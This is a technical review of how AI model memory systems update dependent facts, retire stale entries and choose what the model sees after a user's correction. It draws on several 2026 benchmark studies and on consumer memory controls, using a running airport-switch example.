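*MEME* (2026) shows how existing memory systems cope when they have to find the dependencies themselves. The test has 100 simulated histories of about 35,000 tokens each, half about a person's life and half about a software project. Three of its six kinds of question concern what should happen after a change:

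- In "cascade" questions, the user has stated a rule that gives the new value. With the parking rule above, the right answer after the switch is the sister's place.
- In "absence" questions, no rule gives a new value, so the right answer is that the assistant no longer knows. The taxi time is like this.
- In "deletion" questions, the user has asked the assistant to forget something, and it should stop reporting it.

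A system gets credit only if it also answered correctly before the change, so a system that never stored the fact can't pass by accident. The test uses made-up names to keep models from answering from general knowledge.

Six systems, all running on GPT-4.1-mini, averaged 62% on repeating a stored detail exactly, but only 3% on cascade questions, 2% on absence and 17% on deletion. GPT-4.1-mini also scored just 3% on both cascade and absence questions with the whole history in its prompt, so search wasn't the only obstacle.

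Fetching more entries barely helped with cascade questions. With 20 or 40 results, the prompt already contained both the rule and the change in 45% of the cascade failures and 84% of the absence failures, but the model still gave the old value. Instructing the model to find the rule and check whether its source had changed before answering raised scores for systems whose search had found the evidence. An embedding search reached 34% on cascade questions and 42% on absence questions. But the same instructions made the model much worse at repeating simple facts.

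The best results came from using a stronger model to maintain the memory. The costs below are per history, including its questions, and each row covers only 20 histories:

| Memory system and the model maintaining it | Cascade | Absence | Exact recall | Listing every past value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text file, GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 8% | 95% | 70% | $0.065 |
| One text file, Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 60% | 60% | 20% | $1.52 |
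| Mem0, GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 70% | 10% | $0.144 |
| Mem0, Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 0% | 95% | 35% | $2.04 |

With the text file, Opus wrote down each value and what it depended on. When a change arrived, it searched for these notes and updated the dependent values immediately, so a later search found the new value stated directly. This cost about 23 times as much as using GPT-4.1-mini. The system also became much worse at listing a fact's earlier values, so it seems to have repeated the mistake of overwriting them.

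The same model hardly helped Mem0, which breaks conversations into separate facts and loses the "if" that connected two of them. A developer who wants dependent facts to update therefore has to store the dependency, however good the model is. Prices and models have changed since this test, so the 23-fold figure is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for estimating current costs.

### Leaving the check until later

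It would take less work to store the links but not follow them when a correction arrives. The model could instead check a note's source just before relying on it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether models do this and found that they mostly don't.

In the main scenario, an agent inherits six one-line notes from earlier work at a company that is losing customers. One note warns that a targeted discount hurt customer retention and must not be used again. Each note links to the record behind it, and the agent may open two records before it acts. In half the tests, a newer record has withdrawn the warning, but nobody has updated the note.

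The six models in the first run opened the record behind the warning 20% of the time. When Nakayashiki removed only the warning from the note, the rate rose to 67%. Models seem less likely to check the record when a note reads like a settled rule. When the warning was out of date, the models still followed it in 77% of decisions, and the figure in two further runs was 75%.

The models almost always followed the newer record when it was opened for them. When the software used one of the two checks to do this, the number of decisions that matched the record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. For ten other models, most of them from different companies, the number rose from 92 to 247 out of 250.

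Nakayashiki also tried two cheaper fixes:

- Showing the date of the latest record next to each note had no clear effect. Several notes had newer records, and the dates didn't show which change mattered.
- One added sentence told the agents to prefer checking notes that ruled out one of the options. Decisions matching the current record rose from 16 to 150 out of 150.

The second fix looks almost too good, partly because the scenario favors it. The outdated warning ruled out the very action the situation made attractive, so a rule about prohibitions was bound to point to that warning. The agents also had only six notes, and when they could open four records instead of two, they chose the right one 89% of the time without help. But an assistant with thousands of entries will never be able to check most of them, which is a good reason to follow the links when the correction arrives.

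Suppose a travel assistant once told a separate booking agent, "Don't book from JFK, the user can't get there in time", and the user has since moved to Queens. The booking agent will probably still follow the note. The software should find the note through its link to the old address and mark it unknown.

### Retiring too much

A system that follows links carelessly can discard many valid facts about a user after one correction. Suppose a user first says "I always fly from Newark, and I like aisle seats", then corrects the airport. If the software links both facts to that first message and treats the whole message as outdated, it loses the seat preference too. The link has to record that one fact depends on another, not only that both came from the same message.

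Mistakes also build up along a chain. If each link is right 90% of the time, a chain of three is entirely right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). One precaution is to let the software replace values only where the user stated a rule, and mark everything else it reaches as "unknown". If it marks a value "unknown" by mistake, the user has to answer a question or the software has to look the value up, whereas a mistaken replacement puts a false fact in the store.

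The published tests provide little evidence about this risk. PACMI never retired an entry wrongly, but every entry its links reached in the test was affected, so it could not have followed a chain too far. PACMI also gives an entry the strictest state that any chain of links leads to, so "User lives in New Jersey" would need verification after the switch to JFK, even though the Hoboken flat still supports it.

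As another precaution, the assistant can show the user what a change will affect before making it. Software engineers call this impact analysis. *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that does this for lists of written instructions, such as the notes that coding agents read or the design of a game. When the user adds something new, the interface highlights existing items that may conflict, using red for those that need attention and pink for ambiguous ones. The user can then edit or delete each item, ask for a rewrite, or have the software revise everything at once.

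Twelve people used both this interface and ChatGPT's Canvas editor, where they asked for changes by chat. Half of them settled into flagging the conflicts first and then handling them one at a time, although the interface could have revised the whole list for them. Participants felt more in control with this interface than with Canvas and didn't report a higher workload. The study was small, and someone who has just asked for a flight will have less patience than participants who had come to edit a document.

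Vaithilingam and colleagues also point out that resolving one conflict can create another. A short message from the assistant at the right moment may be enough to handle this: "I've switched you to JFK. Your taxi time was for Newark, so I'll look up the new one." The assistant should ask only about what it can't look up, such as whether the user wants to keep a parking subscription.

### Correcting a memory in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini

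Users of the big consumer assistants can repair some of this themselves. The current help pages describe these controls, though they vary by plan and region:

| Assistant | To correct a fact | To delete it | What else may still contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Tell ChatGPT, or edit the memory summary or saved memory | Delete it from the summary and from saved memories | Past and archived chats, files, connected apps |
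| Claude | Tell Claude, or edit the topic in memory settings | Delete the topic | Past chats, project memory |
| Gemini | Edit the saved item under "Personal context" | Delete the saved item | Past chats, connected apps |

For a change like the switch to JFK, correcting the fact is usually enough. Deletion is for things the user wants gone, and it takes more work.

In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat in place. OpenAI tells users to remove the information everywhere it appears, including the summary. Deletion can take time to take effect everywhere, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up. Some replies have a "Sources" button that helps users find the chat, file or email behind an outdated answer,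 although it may not list everything that influenced the reply.

Claude used to summarise conversations after they ended. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, it now saves short topic files during the chat, and a correction to one file applies to every later conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* adds that deleting a chat doesn't remove the memories made from it. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats, so an old conversation about Newark can turn up even after the user has corrected the topic file. Chat search has its own switch. Each project has a separate memory that may need the same correction. A few organisations still have the older version, which rebuilds its summary every 24 hours.

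Gemini keeps a list of things the user asked it to remember, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how to edit or delete them. Facts Gemini picked up from chats or from connected apps such as Gmail are harder to remove. Google says the user must delete every chat that contains the information and disconnect the app that holds it, or Gemini could find it again in whichever source is left. If the user changes or deletes something in the connected app itself, the change may take days to reach Gemini. In June 2026, Android Authority's *Gemini 'Personal snapshot' will make it a breeze* reported that Google was preparing a simpler way for users to see and correct the information Gemini has about them.

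Fixing the airport in any of these products may not fix the parking or the taxi time. After making the correction, the user can open a new chat and ask, "When should my taxi come for a 9am flight?" If the answer still assumes the drive to Newark, the taxi time needs correcting too.

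## Choosing what the model is shown

After the search finds the JFK correction, the software still has to decide what else to put in the prompt. If it includes the Newark entry too, the model may use that entry, even when the prompt shows which one is newer.

### When the model sees both values

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm one old entry can do. They gave the model 74 MemoryAgentBench questions about facts that had changed, each with four numbered statements. One version contained the current statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the old statement took the place of one unrelated statement. They told the model that a higher number meant a newer statement, which replaced any older one it contradicted.

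| Model | Correct without the old statement | Correct with the old statement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

All 50 wrong answers gave the old value.

Longer prompts made the problem worse. When Poikarayil and colleagues increased the retrieved text from about four statements to about 34, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, even though the prompt always included the current statement. Fetching more entries can bring in a correction that a smaller search would miss, but it also gives the model more text to sort through.

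These figures probably overstate the problem for a personal assistant, because the old statements in MemoryAgentBench are true and familiar (for example, that Emma Watson played Hermione Granger) and the new ones are false.

Familiarity is a less likely explanation for the results on StaleBench, which uses real changes. The two models that Murshed tested could answer only 8.8% and 24.4% of its questions without the stored statements. Murshed compared a store that had retired old versions of statements with one that had kept everything. Both stores ranked the same statement first for every question. With no dates in the prompt, the models scored 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points higher with the store that had retired old versions.

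Sorting the results to put the newest entry first doesn't solve this, because the old entry is still just below it. One of Murshed's two models answered worse after this sorting.

### Why a model picks the old value

A model can encode the correction and still not use it. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B when they answered with an old value. A simple classifier reading that activity still gave the current value an average probability of more than 80%.

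Guo and colleagues trace part of the error to attention, the process by which a model weighs the different parts of its prompt as it writes. In a simplified model with one layer, each entry gets a score, and the current entry's share of the attention is

share = e^(current score) / (e^(current score) + the sum of e^(old score) over all old entries)

Suppose the JFK entry scores 1 higher than each Newark entry. With one Newark entry in the block, JFK gets 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or 73% of the attention. With five, it gets 2.72 / (2.72 + 5), or 35%. Real models have many layers, so we can't use the formula to predict how often they will be wrong, but it shows how several copies of an old fact can outweigh a correction the model is reading.

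Repeated changes have a similar effect. In *Diagnosing Retrieval Bias Under Multiple In-Context Knowledge Updates in Large Language Models*, Qiao, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of successive values, such as the presidents of Italy, and asked for the earliest and the latest. The real lists averaged about nine values. Llama 3.1 8B gave the earliest value correctly 96.3% of the time but the latest only 75.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 99.4% and 88.4%.

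Instructions helped little. When Qiao and colleagues told the models to treat the earlier values as obsolete, accuracy on the latest value rose to 76.8% for Llama and fell to 87.8% for Qwen. Asking them to read the list as one chain of updates raised Llama's accuracy to 84.8% but added less than a point for Qwen.

### How stronger models do

Stronger models handle simple changes much better. Guo and colleagues wrote long conversations in which one detail, such as a meeting room or a locker number, changed 256 times. GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 conversations, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly.

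They also had four reasoning models make bookings and schedules from requirements that kept changing. With the full history in the prompt, the models chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. In the remaining cases the reply was missing or unusable, and no reply recognizably followed an outdated requirement.

Strong models still often failed when each change depended on earlier ones. In one task, models were given a log of 2,048 operations on 16 storage slots and asked which parcel a given slot now held. Many of the operations moved parcels between slots. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and reached its output limit without answering nine others. When the prompt listed the final contents of the slots instead, both models answered all 40 correctly.

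A change of airport is far simpler than that log, so a strong model will probably choose JFK if the block contains both entries and the user wrote "from now on". A builder who uses a small model to save money can't assume it will do the same. Even a strong model depends on what the memory system provides. In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026), GPT-5.6 answered questions using six memory systems, and its overall accuracy ranged from 42.8% with Mem0 to 95.5% with A-MEM.

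### Four ways to build the memory block

For the airport question, the software could give the model any of these:

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Everything, unlabelled | "I always fly from Newark, so book my flights from Newark" and "No, use JFK from now on" |
| Everything, with dates and labels | "Replaced (10 January): I always fly from Newark, so book my flights from Newark" and "Current (3 June): No, use JFK from now on" |
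| Current entries only | "No, use JFK from now on" |
| Value picked by code | "Departure airport: JFK" |

In a hard drop, the software removes the entries it judges stale, so the model sees only current ones. This works best if the software has stored the correction as a sentence that makes sense on its own. Without the Newark entry, "No, use JFK from now on" does not show that the user was talking about flights.

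Suppose the software has made a mistake and marked JFK as replaced and Newark as current. The methods then fail in different ways:

- An unlabelled block is unaffected, and the model can still infer from "from now on" that JFK is current.
- A labelled block contains JFK, but the label steers the model away from it.
- A current-only block contains only Newark, so no model could answer correctly.
- Code that goes by date still picks JFK. It would pick Newark if an imported chat had the wrong date.

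If the model is shown both the old and the current value, their wording and order matter. Guo and colleagues tested conversations that repeated an old preference shortly before the question. Describing it as "no longer current" raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.7% to 98.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.3% to 62.5%. But even when the old value was clearly marked, Qwen gave it as the answer 36.7% of the time if the repeat came near the end of the conversation, compared with 14.8% if it came much earlier. A builder who includes history should therefore put it first and the current value last.

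### When dropping old entries helps and when it harms

Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, compared unlabelled, labelled and current-only blocks. The test has 530 questions about invented people, with about ten memories for each question. Because software generated the memories, the right label for each one was known. With perfect labels, a hard drop helped all three models:

| Model | Everything, unlabelled | Current entries only | Gain in points |
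|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.0% | 77.5% | 17.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.8% | 76.0% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 58.3% | 81.7% | 23.4 |

The gain came from removing text. When Vinayaka used the same headings and bullet points but removed nothing, accuracy rose by 0.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and fell by 2.3 for Haiku. Either change could be due to chance.

Vinayaka then replaced a growing share of the labels with random wrong ones, using 204 of the questions. With the worst labels, the hard drop lowered accuracy by about 18 points for all three models. A second run, with GPT-4o-mini only, also included labelled blocks. The middle columns show the change in accuracy, in points, compared with an unlabelled block:

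| Labels that were right | Everything, labelled | Current entries only | Current fact wrongly dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +15.7 | +18.1 | 0% |
| 89.4% | +9.3 | +10.8 | 5.4% |
| 83.2% | +5.4 | +7.4 | 9.3% |
| 73.7% | −2.0 | +1.5 | 16.7% |
| 61.2% | −11.8 | −9.8 | 25.5% |
| 54.7% | −11.8 | −12.3 | 27.9% |

Keeping everything with labels did slightly worse than the hard drop at every level except the last, where the two were about equal. The current fact was always in the prompt, but wrong labels still led the model to wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and it had to reply without explanation. A stronger model might detect that a label conflicts with the words "from now on".

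In a separate test with Haiku, Vinayaka made the software either keep stale entries or drop current ones by mistake, and dropping current ones did more harm. At an error rate of 20%, the hard drop gained 18.0 points when the software kept stale entries but only 4.7 when it dropped current ones. At 40%, the hard drop gained 10.7 points in the first case and lost 3.3 in the second.

When memories are labelled badly, the hard drop can also remove facts that never changed, such as a user's peanut allergy. For 34 of the questions, the memories contained no conflict. GPT-4o-mini answered all of these correctly from the unlabelled block, but only about 71% of them after the hard drop with the worst labels.

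No single level of label accuracy makes a hard drop safe. In the test with random errors, the hard drop stopped helping once label accuracy fell to between 67% and 76%, depending on the model. Yet with a simple rule-based labeller that was right 81.2% of the time, the gain was at most 2.6 points. The labeller's main fault was treating an exact repeat as a duplicate, so it would miss a user's switch back to Newark.

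### Testing which method to use

Since overall label accuracy is a poor guide, Vinayaka suggests comparing the answers directly. For the travel assistant, the test would go like this:

1. Collect requests with known right answers, including real corrections and facts that never changed.
2. Run the memory software as it will run in use, with its own labels and its own mistakes.
3. Answer half the requests twice, once from an unlabelled block and once from current entries only.
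4. Choose the hard drop only if it gives more right answers.
5. Check the choice on the other half.

Vinayaka tried this with 102 questions in each half, at six levels of label error. The test chose the hard drop at the three lowest levels and the unlabelled block at the three highest:

| Policy | Accuracy on the second half |
|---|---|
| Always unlabelled | 56.9% |
| Always labelled | 58.3% |
| Always hard drop | 64.1% |
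| Chosen by the test | 65.5% |
| Best possible choice at each level | 66.2% |

The average gain over always dropping is small, but at the worst level the hard drop scored 46.1% and the unlabelled block 56.9%. The sample was also barely large enough, since the choice at two of the six levels depended on a difference of one question out of 102, and one of those choices was wrong. A builder should use several hundred requests if possible, and count how often the hard drop removes the fact a request needs.

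Vinayaka recommends keeping everything unlabelled when nobody has run such a test. That avoids the worst losses, but the models answered only about 60% of the questions correctly that way, so the approach needs improving. The software can also treat facts differently. It can drop the old airport when a reliable rule has matched the two entries, and keep both when the match is doubtful. When it keeps both, it can still show the date of each statement, which comes from the message record and doesn't depend on the software's judgement about which entry is current.

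### Letting code pick the latest value

In Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, the model doesn't have to find the relevant entries and choose between them in one step. For the airport question, their method would work like this:

1. The software fetches the ten entries that best match the request.
2. A model lists every entry about the user's departure airport, with its date, and doesn't choose between them.
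3. Code picks the entry with the latest date and returns its value, JFK.

They tested the method on MemoryAgentBench's longest histories, using the statement numbers as dates. It answered 82% of single-fact questions correctly with GPT-4o-mini and 93% with GPT-4o. The best earlier result they list is 60%, from GPT-4o with the whole history in its prompt.

Using code for the final step added little. Averaged over four history lengths, GPT-4o-mini scored 78.0% with the full method, 76.0% when a model did the final step instead of code, and 67.2% when it answered directly from the same ten statements. On the longest histories, code and the model did equally well at the final step. Most of the gain seems to come from listing the candidates before choosing, although the direct version also used a different prompt and a setting that made its output more random. Code is still useful because it always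 makes the same choice from the same list, and a developer can test the rule separately.

The method did not improve accuracy on 45 update questions from LongMemEval. It answered 26 correctly, compared with 29 for direct answering, a difference that could be chance. Direct answering got five questions right that the method got wrong. Three needed a yes or no, one was about the previous value, and one covered a period of time. Picking the latest value was wrong for the last two, as it would be for "Which airport did I use before I switched?"

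Picking by date alone would also fail on the travel site's email, so the code should apply the source order described earlier before it compares dates.

A builder can also give the model the chosen value without hiding the conversation. Guo and colleagues added a reminder of the current value just before the question. Accuracy rose from 37.6% to 88.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 41.7% to 65.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's answers still often didn't match the reminder, so there is a case for also removing the old value when the new one is certain.

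### Questions that take more than one step

Suppose the user asks, "How long is the taxi to my airport?" The store contains an entry recording the switch to JFK and two others: "The taxi to Newark takes 30 minutes" and "The taxi to JFK takes 50 minutes". The assistant has to work out which airport the user means and then find the taxi time for it.

Reddy and Challaram handle such questions by splitting them into steps and picking the latest value at each one. On the longest histories, this method answered only 27% correctly with GPT-4o-mini and 41% with GPT-4o. Most failures began with a mistake in the first step, which made the later steps look for the wrong thing. *Contract Memory Compiler* (Song, Xing and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to a newer model, HY4-preview, which scored 60.75% averaged over all history lengths, compared with 51.5% for GPT-4o.

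Song and colleagues do better by working out which values are current before any question arrives. Their software extracts simple facts from the history and keeps the latest value of each. When a question comes in, it starts from the names in the question and follows the current facts from one to the next, up to five steps. For the taxi question, it would go from the user to JFK and from JFK to the 50-minute taxi. The model then receives the original sentences those facts came from.

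The order of these operations turned out to matter a great deal:

| How the software chose the evidence | Single-step questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Settled current values, then followed them | 97.25% | 78.25% |
| Followed the old values, then updated what it had found | 97.25% | 21.50% |
| Keyword search over current facts | 97.50% | 20.75% |

Software that chooses evidence before applying the correction could use the old airport preference to select the taxi time to Newark. Updating the airport afterwards gives the model "JFK" and "The taxi to Newark takes 30 minutes". Both are true, but the taxi time to JFK is missing. The order made no difference for single-step questions.

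On the longest histories, the multi-step score was lower, at 61.0%. The method also relies on the latest statement being right and on extraction naming the same fact the same way each time. Consistent naming is easier with MemoryAgentBench's short, regular sentences than it would be in a real conversation.

### Serving questions about the past

It might seem helpful to tell the model about the change as well as the result, as in "The departure airport was Newark and is now JFK". Yadav tested this on the 130 changed software facts, with questions about the current value:

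| What the model received | Correct | Old value given |
|---|---|---|
| Current value only | 95.4% | 0.8% |
| "Was A; is now B" | 84.6% | 14.6% |

Adding the history lowered the model's score by almost 11 points, even though the history was accurate and clearly worded. The model had 7 billion parameters, so a stronger one would probably lose less. But history helps little with an ordinary question about the present, so there is no reason to accept even a small loss.

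Yadav concludes that a memory should have separate views for current values and for history. The software then chooses the view that suits the question:

| Request | What the block should contain |
|---|---|
| "Which airport should you book my flights from?" | JFK |
| "Which airport did I use in March?" | Newark, with the dates it applied |
| "When did I switch airports?" | Both, with dates |
| "How early should I leave for Newark on Friday?" | JFK as the current airport, Newark as the former one, and Friday's booking |

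The last request is about the future, but the current view alone isn't enough for it, because the user may have booked Friday's trip before the switch.

Cancelled plans need similar care. In *Knowing the Store*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) describe a user who plans a Saturday hike and then cancels it. Their memory system normally hides every inactive entry, and with that setting it passed only 5% of questions about cancelled plans. If the software hides the plan and leaves no trace of the cancellation, the assistant can't tell the user that the hike is off. The cancellation belongs in the current view because it is a current fact.

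The software also has to recognise what kind of question the user is asking. *CALM* (2026) has separate instructions for each kind. For a question about an updated fact, the model first checks a table of updates and takes the newest supported value. For a question about dates or the order of events, it starts from a table of dated events. Phrases such as "before I switched" make the choice easy, but "What's my usual airport for family trips?" is harder to classify because it could be about a habit that has ended.

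When the software can't tell, it could show the current value with a note that an older one exists, without giving that older value. Mullick and Tüzün tested similar summaries, which list the names of changed facts and count the inactive entries but omit the values. Models could often judge from these summaries whether the store held outdated information relevant to the question, though with short lists, simply comparing the question with the names for similarity worked about as well. Mullick and Tüzün didn't test whether the summaries improve answers. For the travel assistant, the block might contain "Departure airport: JFK (earlier value available)", and the model could request the history only if the user's question needs it.
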